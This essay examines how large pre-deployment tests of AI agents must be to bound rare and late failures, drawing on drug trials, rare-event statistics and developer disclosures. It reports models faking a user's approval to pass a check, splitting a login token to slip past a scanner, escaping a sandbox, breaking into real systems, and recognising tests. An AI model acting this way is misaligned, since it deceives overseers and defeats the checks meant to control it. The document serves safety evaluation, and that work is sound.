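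Drug regulators have for decades combined many short treatments with fewer long ones. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline on drugs for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening, recommends that about 1,500 people take a new drug before approval. Usually 300 to 600 of them should take it for six months, and at least 100 for a year. Most side effects first appear within a few months, but some serious ones may take more than six months. The guideline describes the figure of 100 as largely a matter of judgement, and recommends more or longer treatment if animal studies or similar drugs suggest late harm.

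A test of agents could follow the same pattern, with 1,000 one-hour runs, 400 ten-hour runs and 100 hundred-hour runs. To estimate token use, suppose an agent takes 60 steps an hour, each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, and the harness cuts the history to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000. The last column applies if every run is clean. In that column, longer runs also count as evidence about their early hours.

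| Length of run | Runs | Agent-hours | Tokens read | Most that could fail by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.2% |
| 10 hours | 400 | 4,000 | 25 billion | 0.6% |
| 100 hours | 100 | 10,000 | 66 billion | 3% |

The hundred longest runs are 7% of all runs but use two thirds of the hours and about 70% of the tokens. An hour of a 100-hour run uses about 3.6 times as many tokens as a one-hour run because the agent usually has a longer history to reread. Providers often charge less for reread text, so the difference in price is smaller. The text that agents write adds little to the total. Infrathon's 150 runs produced about 180 tokens of visible output per action.

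The test takes 100 hours even with all 1,500 agents running at once. If the agent will work for a month in real use, the longest runs take a month. Testers have to repeat those runs in full for every new version of the agent, unless they can start some from saved states.

The drug guideline lets companies apply for approval with six months of data and send the one-year results later, which reduces the same delay. The United States and Japan require those results before approval, while Europe may accept them afterwards. A developer could similarly release an agent for ten-hour jobs while the 100-hour runs continue.

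The longest runs should also match real use in length, measured in whichever unit drives the failure, such as hours or steps. *Stateless Language Agents* notes that clock time includes delays from the model's provider and from the programs that grade the work. An agent that spends 90 of its 100 hours waiting for other software may never fill its memory. To find failures caused by full memory, the tester needs to run the agent for enough steps to fill it several times, however many hours that takes.

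## Can rare failures be forecast without waiting for them?

An agent that completes 1,000 runs without causing harm may have come close to causing it in ten of them, but failure-free testing counts all 1,000 runs alike. Testers can learn more from the same amount of testing if they measure how likely each run was to fail, or if they make failures more common and then correct for the increase. Most research on these methods concerns single answers from language models, so applying them to long runs requires extra assumptions.

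### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces an unwanted behavior its elicitation probability, p. Their method predicts how high p will be for the riskiest query in a much larger set than the one they tested:

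1. Estimate p for each query in an evaluation set of, say, 1,000. The tester can sample many answers to each query, or calculate the model's probability of writing one particular harmful text.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, which runs from about 1 in 1,000 for the top query to 1 in 100 for the tenth.
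4. Fit a straight line to the ten points, extend it to 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events. The highest of many random values tends to follow one of three distributions, and for one of them, the Gumbel, these points fall on a line. −ln p then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

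Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries each have a failure probability p of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or 0.75 times its earlier value. The forecast multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again for each further tenfold step in rarity.

| Share of queries | −ln p | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
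| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |

The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the second measurement had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the last row would be about 6%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler forecast, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the sampled queries instead of a line to the top ten, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler forecast.

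A typical forecast was more accurate than the average suggests, since 72% came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the queries. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

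The forecast works only if the points beyond the test stay on the line and the test includes the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested, in one example by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

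### From queries to agent runs

Jones and colleagues came closest to testing agents' behavior with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying data out. They varied the model's instructions and forecast the highest chance that it would pick the bad option. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.06 orders of magnitude, but picking an option is very different from taking that action during a job.

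Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to whole episodes, which they believe was its first use outside language-model behavior. Their agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding any traps. The score for each layout is how far the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible one. Only about 0.15% of layouts contain traps, so 1,920 layouts in use include about three with traps on average. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none, which would leave the forecast with no information about traps.

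They then trained the agent to be easier to forecast by penalizing the gap between the forecast and the actual worst results on training layouts. This cut the forecast's squared error on new layouts by a factor of 14 and also improved the agent's results. However, the setting is tiny compared with a long software project.

Nobody seems to have tested the forecast on long runs by language-model agents, and the running time required would be a serious obstacle. A tester can calculate p for a short text directly from the model's word probabilities, but has to estimate it for a ten-hour job by repeating the job. Repeating each of 1,000 ten-hour tasks a hundred times would take a million agent-hours, and the tester would still see no failures 90% of the time on a task with a p of 0.1%. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping queries that are clearly not among the riskiest ten, which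 should help with agents too.

Even a successful version would extend the results to more runs of the same length, not to longer ones.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The forecast needs good estimates of p, and small values of p take many samples to estimate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness.

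To avoid sampling on that scale, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by

(its probability under the original model)/(its probability under the altered model)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it once in ten. In 500 samples, the altered model produces about 50 harmful answers, while the original would probably produce none. If each harmful answer has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimated rate for the original model is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of direct sampling.

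A precise estimate for one question may not apply to a close paraphrase. Rewording one question to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. Testers therefore still need to test many queries, and can use the estimates in a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues.

Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but leave testing it to future work. The weight for a whole run is the product of the weights for its steps, so small differences compound. Suppose the weight at each step is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 100 runs of 100 steps are equivalent to about 37 runs of the original model. With 1,000 steps per run, about 21,000 runs are equivalent to one, because a few very large weights dominate the result.

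Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to control this by training a failure-prone copy of the model while checking how uneven the weights become. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method needed on average over 800 times less computing than direct sampling. They tested only the appearance of particular tokens, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. The result is encouraging for very rare events in short texts, but it doesn't show whether the weights stay manageable over thousands of steps.

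### Starting from saved late states

A tester who is worried about failures at hour 95 can save an agent's files and history at hour 90 and start new runs from there. Ten runs of 90 hours, each continued ten times for another ten hours, give 100 runs through the last ten hours and take 1,900 agent-hours, compared with 10,000 for 100 full runs.

The 100 continuations share only ten histories. If 5% of runs lose an important rule before hour 90, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten saved states has lost it, and more continuations from those states won't reveal the failures that this early loss causes. Saving more histories is expensive, but it helps more than running more continuations from the same ten.

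Saving an agent's files takes little time or storage. *RippleCP* (2026) reports that saving a coding agent's workspace and history took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring it took 9.7 seconds, with a compressed size of about 14 megabytes. The saved copy left out running programs and open tool sessions, so a failure that depends on a program having run for days might disappear after a restore.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt intermediate states by rerunning an agent's recorded commands and checking that every result matched. This worked for 70 of 94 coding runs. The others failed because they printed values that changed each time. Real jobs that use web searches or live databases would presumably be harder to replay, and leaving them out would bias a test towards simple environments.

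From each rebuilt state, the researchers restarted the agent several times and measured how often it succeeded. This showed where each failed run's chance of success had dropped most, but took 331 restarts per run. AI judges that read the same records were a poor substitute. Of the 162 steps they marked as the first mistake, only 7 were where the chance of success dropped most. The judges followed the rubric that Rahman and colleagues had used to train and test their error detector, so labels of that kind may not show where a run lost its chance of success.

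In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI starts from real use on a much larger scale. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model write one. Across several releases, the predicted rates of 20 kinds of bad behavior were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates OpenAI later saw. The method can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

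In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of their large errors came from differences between the simulated and real tools, not from changes in what users asked.

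OpenAI also restarted 120,000 of its employees' coding-agent runs, using another model to imitate the tools so that no command reached a live system. At first, the imitation fooled a judge 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original run, the code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

This is good evidence that testers can reproduce a realistic moment in an agent's work. But the main study generated only one new reply per conversation, so it didn't test what happens over the next ten hours. A state left by an older model may also contain different mistakes from the ones the new model would have made.

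### Putting the agent under stress

Manufacturers often run electronic parts hot so that they fail sooner, a method called accelerated life testing. The standard formula for heat, the Arrhenius equation, says that raising the temperature from T₁ to T₂ speeds up a chemical process by a factor of

exp[(E/k_B) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where E is the energy the process needs to get started, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. With E = 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so 1,000 hours in an oven represent 78,000 hours of use. If E is really 0.5, the factor is only 22.

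The result applies to normal use only if heat speeds up the process that causes failures there, and does so by a known factor. An oven can melt a plastic cover that would never melt at 55°C, and it won't speed up failures caused by vibration.

A tester might stress an agent with broken tools, conflicting instructions or a password left where the agent can find it. Suppose an agent makes 60 tool calls an hour, one call in 1,000 fails, and the agent responds to one failed call in 500 by doing something harmful. It then does harm about once every 8,300 hours. If the tester makes one call in ten fail, the agent does harm about once every 83 hours, and dividing that rate by 100 gives the rate in normal use.

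A test can make tool calls fail more often than normal, then divide the measured rate of harm by the same factor, but this works only if each failed call carries the same risk as before. If harm requires two failed calls in a row, breaking 100 times as many calls makes it 10,000 times as common, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate 100 times too high. If frequent failures make the agent more careful or make it give up early, the estimate will be too low. Running the test at several failure rates, such as one call in 10, 30 and 100, would show whether harm falls in proportion to failed calls. Harm that happens while all the tools are working needs a separate test.

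A simpler approach is to measure how often the agent fails when a fault occurs and multiply that rate by how often the fault occurs in real use. In the study of deliberately broken tools described earlier, 6% to 26% of affected runs ended in an invented answer. If such a fault affected one real run in 1,000, the agent would invent an answer about once in every 3,800 to 17,000 runs. The tester would need reliable records of tool faults, but could collect them without waiting for the agent to fail.

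Stress can also make late-onset failures appear sooner. When Chen forced an early compaction, the agent failed for the same reason as in a long run, because the summary left out a rule. A test that only fills the agent's history with random text might produce a different failure.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) applies stress to the model itself. Its main example is a Qwen3-8B model trained to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through timing. The model still wrote an ordinary, unsafe comparison occasionally, but so rarely that 2,000 samples typically contained none.

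One method estimates how rarely a safety-trained model fails by shifting its word probabilities in the opposite direction to the safety training. The shift continued past the original model, from before that training, until 124 of 1,024 samples failed. Over part of the range, the logarithm of the failure rate changed in a nearly straight line, and extending that line back to the safe model gave an estimate of its failure rate. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. The method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 labeled samples.

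The conditions resemble those for testing a part by heating it. The line bends once most samples fail, so measuring under too much stress gives the wrong slope. In longer pieces of code, failures took several forms, and the altered model didn't always produce all of them. An estimate misses any kind of failure that is common in use but absent under stress.

### Copying the runs that come closest to failure

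Some harmful actions come at the end of a series of steps. An agent might meet a restriction, look for a way round it, find a login it shouldn't use, and then use it. If 10% of runs reach the first step, and 10% of the runs that reach each step go on to the next, one run in 10,000 ends in harm.

Multilevel splitting, which *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces to Kahn and Harris in 1951, measures one stage at a time. The tester starts 100 runs and saves the ten or so that meet a restriction. Copies of those make 100 new runs, and the tester counts how many look for a way round it, then repeats the process for the last two stages. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the probability of the rare event is the product of the probabilities of the stages:

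P(harm) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × P(stage 4 | stage 3)

If the copies at each stage are independent and equally likely to reach the next one, four batches of 100 copies give an estimate with a typical error of about 60%. Direct testing would need roughly 25,000 runs to do as well. Copies that share most of their history provide less information, as with saved states. The method also doesn't shorten long runs, since an agent still needs 100 hours to reach a failure in hour 100.

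Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied a version of splitting to text. They paused the model at intervals, grouped the unfinished texts by how likely they seemed to end in the rare event, copied the likelier ones and dropped some of the others. Each text had a weight, so that copying didn't change the total probability of its group. The estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped.

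In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of writing something toxic. The average of 40 estimates from the best version of the method was within 5% of the true value, but a single estimate was typically off by more than the value itself. This version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. When Liu and colleagues grouped texts only by how toxic they already were, the method was less than half as efficient.

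Splitting therefore depends on a good measure of how close a run is to failing. Yang and colleagues point out that "the agent deleted important data" is either true or false, with no obvious halfway value. The ideal measure is the chance that the run will eventually fail, but that is what the tester is trying to estimate. Shen and colleagues estimate something similar by restarting runs, but hundreds of restarts per run would take as much computation as splitting saves.

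The agent's own uncertainty isn't a good replacement. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents doing long research tasks and found that early uncertainty didn't predict failure. Confidence became a useful signal only at the end, when it rose by 15 percentage points in correct runs and fell by 6 in incorrect ones. By then, little of the run is left to copy. Splitting looks most useful for harm with visible stages, such as getting past a restriction, and least useful for sudden mistakes.

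### Failures that nobody has defined

All of these methods require the tester to define the failure before measuring it. The forecast needs a p for a named behavior, importance sampling needs a judge that recognizes the behavior, and splitting needs a scale of how close a run is to it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the event before estimating its probability or exploring what such events look like. A tester who has never thought of a failure could therefore produce a thousand examples of it without counting any.

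One way to find unexpected failures is to read the model's outputs as well as count the expected failures. OpenAI ran an automated search for new kinds of misconduct over its simulated conversations. The search found calculator hacking, the only new kind that OpenAI identified in the real traffic it studied. OpenAI ran this test on past releases, so it shows only that the search would have caught the problem if used at the time. OpenAI's tests built from earlier incidents, by contrast, cover only known failures.

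Simple searches can work too. Wang and colleagues found the crashes caused by content filters by scanning the raw text of failed runs. Existing lists of failure types had no category for them.

Testers can also keep the runs and grade them again if their definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story after sampling and reused the same texts. Their estimates for the broadest definition were off by 1% to 14%, while estimates from two methods that targeted the original definition during sampling were off by about 60%. Targeting one narrow failure reduces the number of samples needed, but it also produces fewer examples of anything else.

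A broad definition of failure also helps. For example, "the agent changed something outside its folder" includes failures with many causes that nobody has listed, though it misses harm the agent does inside the folder or by making a false report.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of catastrophic behavior without finding any input that causes it. Such a method could account for failures that no search would find, but it would still need catastrophe to be defined precisely enough to assign it a probability.

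## How large should a test before deployment be?

The size of a test should depend on how much work the agents will do in real use and how many failures the operator will accept during that work. An office with one agent needs far fewer test hours than a company with thousands, even if the agents are identical.

### A procedure, worked through for one fleet

Suppose a company plans to run 10,000 agents for 8 hours a day. It could size its test in eight steps:

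1. Define the failure, and how serious it must be to count. Here it is any deletion or publication of company data that nobody authorized.
2. Choose the clock. The company uses agent-hours. If it thought that failures followed steps or compactions more closely, it would count those.
3. Estimate the exposure in real use. In 30 days, the fleet works 10,000 × 8 × 30 = 2.4 million agent-hours.
4. Set a tolerable rate. The company accepts an average of one serious failure in 30 days, or one per 2.4 million agent-hours.
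5. State how the hazard rate changes during a run. The company assumes that it is constant.
6. Choose the longest run, which should be as long as the longest run in real use. Each agent will spend 30 days on one project, so a run lasts 240 hours.
7. Calculate the number of runs. By the rule of three, 95% confidence takes 7.2 million agent-hours without a failure, which is 30,000 runs.
8. Fix the stopping rule in advance. The test ends after 30,000 clean runs or at the first serious failure, in which case the agent doesn't pass.

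The test's 7.2 million agent-hours equal 90 days of work for the whole fleet at 8 hours a day. The fleet could finish in 30 days if it ran day and night, in three batches of 10,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.7's 14-hour MirrorCode run cost about $18 an hour, and at that price the test would cost about $129 million.

The test takes 90 days regardless of the fleet's size, because it lasts three times as long as the period in which the operator accepts one failure. A company with 100 agents and the same limit needs only 72,000 agent-hours, but also takes 90 days to complete them.

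An agent that only just meets the limit would almost always fail this test. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to average less than one serious failure per 140 million agent-hours, nearly 60 times better than the company requires. If the company decides before the test starts to allow one failure instead of none, the test would need to run for 11.4 million agent-hours, or 142 days.

Deciding what counts as serious is difficult because many incidents stop just short of harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with different safeguards, reports that Fable 5.1 invented a quotation in which the user agreed to a deletion, which got it past a check that required the user's approval. In another case, it started a second agent with orders falsely attributed to the user, and a safeguard blocked the command. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's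 work with new safeguards, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out, and OpenAI classed the incident as low severity. A company that counts only actual damage would leave out the blocked command and the one that timed out, though either might do damage next time.

The company must also test the system it will use, including any safety filters. When Fable 5.1's safety filters flag a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic reports that this happened in roughly half of the coding runs on one benchmark of attacks on agents. A test without the filters would provide little evidence about how the system behaves in those runs.

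### Stricter limits and other hazard shapes

The next table changes only the tolerable rate.

| Limit for the whole fleet | One failure per | Clean agent-hours needed | Fleet time at 8 hours a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten failures in 30 days | 240,000 hours | 720,000 | 9 days |
| One failure in 30 days | 2.4 million hours | 7.2 million | 90 days |
| One failure in a year | 29 million hours | 88 million | 3 years |
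| A 1% chance of any failure in a year | 2.9 billion hours | 8.7 billion | about 300 years |

The first three limits are averages, so a fleet that averages one failure in 30 days still has a 63% chance of at least one in any given month. The last row is for failures that the company can't accept even once, and no test can be large enough to show that the fleet meets that limit.

Removing agents' ability to cause the failure can help much more than further testing. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 agents need permission to change live data. Restricting permission to those 100 reduces exposure to that failure to 24,000 agent-hours a month, and testing for a limit of one failure in 30 days then takes 72,000 agent-hours without a failure. If the company can reproduce that access in a test environment, the whole fleet could complete those hours in less than a day, though each full-length run would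 still take ten days.

How the risk of failure changes during a run matters just as much when the test uses short runs. In the next table, one 240-hour run in 10,000 fails, as in the original example, but the risk may fall or rise during the run, as described by the Weibull shape parameter k. Each entry is the number of failure-free agent-hours the company needs.

| Hazard rate | 1-hour runs | 8-hour runs | 240-hour runs |
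| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 0.8 million | 1.8 million | 7.2 million |
| Constant (k = 1) | 7.2 million | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
| Rises (k = 1.5) | 112 million | 39 million | 7.2 million |
| Zero until hour 50 | no number is enough | no number is enough | 7.2 million |

With full-length runs, the required total is the same in every row because the company counts clean runs. If all 30,000 runs are clean, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is one in 10,000 runs, no matter when in a run failures happen.

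One-hour runs reduce the total testing time needed only if the hazard falls as a run continues. Suppose the company assumes k = 0.6 and completes 800,000 clean one-hour runs. That result still allows nine serious failures in 30 days if the hazard is actually constant, and about 140 if it rises with k = 1.5. Because the evidence on k is so weak, the company should base its total on full-length runs and use short ones to cover more kinds of work.

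### What developers and evaluators have disclosed

The tests disclosed for Anthropic's models between June and November 2026 are far smaller than this. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit sessions from about 2,100 scenarios. In each session, one AI model set up a situation and tried to provoke bad behavior, and another judged the result. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the sessions lasted. If each had lasted eight hours, they would total about 33,000 agent-hours, less than 0.5% of the fleet test.

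That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a session designed to provoke misbehavior may reveal as much as many hours of ordinary work. For the audit to match ordinary use, each audit hour would have to reveal as much as about 220 ordinary hours, and nobody has measured the real figure. Anthropic describes the absolute scores as often hard to interpret and useful mainly for comparing models.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the audit has limited coverage of very long runs, although it does simulate compaction. Anthropic adds that some behaviors are too rare to measure well with any feasible number of sessions, and calls this an inherent limit of testing behavior.

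Anthropic's staff provided more exposure by using the model before release. Monitoring showed Fable 5.1 getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). A fleet of 10,000 agents that each produce 60 completions an hour would produce 4.8 million in an eight-hour day, and 0.01% of those is 480. The true share may be much lower, and few of the incidents Anthropic describes would count as serious. Still, at that rate, the example's limit of one serious failure per 2.4 million agent-hours is one per 144 million completions, a share about 14,000 times smaller than 0.01%.

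METR's evaluations before release mainly measure what a model can do, not how often it fails. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and used three tasks or benchmarks to supplement information from Anthropic. Its published statement doesn't include the number or length of the runs. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) also had 10 business days and used five tasks, but did not try to assess the model's alignment.

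An evaluation that lasts ten business days, or about two weeks, cannot include a longer run. Completing 7.2 million agent-hours in that time would take more than 20,000 agents running continuously.

A small test can be enough when a failure is common under the right conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of the runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one such failure, but a much larger test without internet access could have missed the problem.

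The incident rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the models might have been online, a rate of one in 47,000. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found all four and nothing else as severe, a rate of one in 120 million. In most of those 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no way to reach a real system, so the first rate is closer to the risk in cybersecurity tests where the model might be online.

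Long runs are feasible, at least in modest numbers. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. The longest listed agent time is 8.7 days, so the runs total at most about 32,000 agent-hours. The project measures research ability, but testers could also search the records of such runs for harmful actions.

OpenAI says tests should match real use in both run length and kind of work, but its account of the long-running model gives no number of runs or hours.

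### When the test outlasts the model

Anthropic released version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That was 69 days after version 5.1. If the company in the example had started its 90-day test of 5.1 on release day, the test would have ended three weeks after 5.2 came out.

The result might still be useful, because people keep using a model after its successor is released. Opus 4.8 was still answering some of Fable 5.1's requests after newer Opus models were released. But a company that always moves to the latest version would never use a model that had completed the test.

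Testing before release saves time, but the model may still change. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before release, and says it tested an early version. Further training could change how often the model fails, so hours the early version ran without a failure might not count towards testing the final one.

More computing power can shorten the test. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If failures depend on the number of steps the agents take, and the agents spend all their time writing, a 90-day test could take as few as 36 days. Fast mode doesn't reduce the time agents spend waiting for other software, or make a failure tied to a particular date appear sooner.

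Accepting some evidence from the previous version, or releasing the agent for short jobs first, would also save time.

### Letting real use finish the test

In a staged deployment, the developer gives the agent to a few users, monitors it closely, and widens access only if it behaves well. The hours of use add to the test and expose the agent to situations that nobody thought to test. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when models meet the full range of real use, and describes using AI models to find them from users' responses. For example, OpenAI paused its long-running model after limited use exposed behavior that the tests had missed.

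Suppose a developer has 240,000 clean agent-hours from testing. It could allow another 240,000 hours of monitored use, then 480,000, doubling the total at each stage. Five doublings would take the total past 7.2 million hours. But even with no failures so far, the failure rate at each stage could still be high enough to cause an average of three failures in the next. To limit that average to one, the developer could add only a third to the total each time, and would need 12 stages to pass 7.2 million hours.

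The method makes sense only for failures that the developer can tolerate a few times, and it works only if the developer notices them. In one incident that OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together later. A monitor that checked one action at a time might have recorded those hours as free of failures.

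Some failures are unacceptable even once, and limited use may not contain them. OpenAI told a model to post its benchmark results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the model got around its sandbox and made one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The submission did little harm because it only revealed a faster way to train a small model. If the model had posted customers' data, closing the page would not have undone the damage.

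Using a model only inside the company that built it is also risky. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside AI developers were plausibly able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people knowing. Agents get their first chance to do this when the developer starts using them internally.

A further objection, made in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, is that patching each new symptom leaves the underlying problem in place. The paper accepts that releasing a model in stages can work if developers use the failures they find to identify that problem. Developers can partly check this by seeing whether *new* kinds of failure become rarer after each round of fixes, since even a patch that treats only the symptom should stop the old ones.

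Staged deployment is still better than treating a small test as proof of a low failure rate. For failures that people can notice and reverse, it's probably the only affordable way to collect millions of agent-hours. For failures that people can't notice or can't reverse, the developer should withhold the permissions that make them possible, at every stage, until it has evidence other than a clean record.

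Developers also need to decide beforehand what result would stop the release. Discussing the biological tests of version 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that scores keep rising but nobody has said what score would have crossed the next threshold. A staged deployment has the same weakness if the developer decides only after a failure whether it was serious enough to stop the release.

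### When the model recognizes the test

All of these calculations assume that agents behave the same way in tests as in real use. Anthropic looks for signs that they don't, using tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. A judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

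A model that thinks it is being tested may behave well or badly. In some of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts Anthropic examined, the model privately treated the situation as a test and behaved well. In others, it judged the environment to be fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. In the four break-ins described above, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but the systems they entered were real. A model that mistakes real work for a test may therefore do more harm than its test results suggest.

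Suppose an agent recognizes a random 43% of its test runs as tests and never fails in those. Only 57% of the failure-free hours then count, so the fleet test must grow from 7.2 million agent-hours to 12.6 million, which takes 158 days. The larger test is expensive, but it solves the problem.

The agent is unlikely to recognize tests at random, though. A password left out to tempt it makes a run look more like a test, so the runs it recognizes as tests may include most of its chances to fail. If it recognizes every test and behaves well only in tests, no number of test hours without a failure can put an upper limit on its failure rate in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

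A model trying to avoid detection could also misbehave so rarely that a test would probably miss it. Anthropic checked whether its models can do this by telling them to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, 1% of the time. It took 4,000 samples in each setting, so a model that followed the instruction would have taken the action about 40 times. Mythos 5.1 sometimes took the action when the prompt supplied a random code or a method for making one, but never when it had to find its own source of randomness. Current models therefore seem bad at failing rarely on purpose, though a model could still wait to misbehave until a particular event that occurs only in real use.

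Making tests more realistic should help. OpenAI's simulated deployment uses real conversations, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that models don't realize they are being tested. In 92% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether a kind of error would become more or less common. But it can only measure behaviors that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages, a rate 720 times the fleet's limit of one serious failure in 144 million completions.
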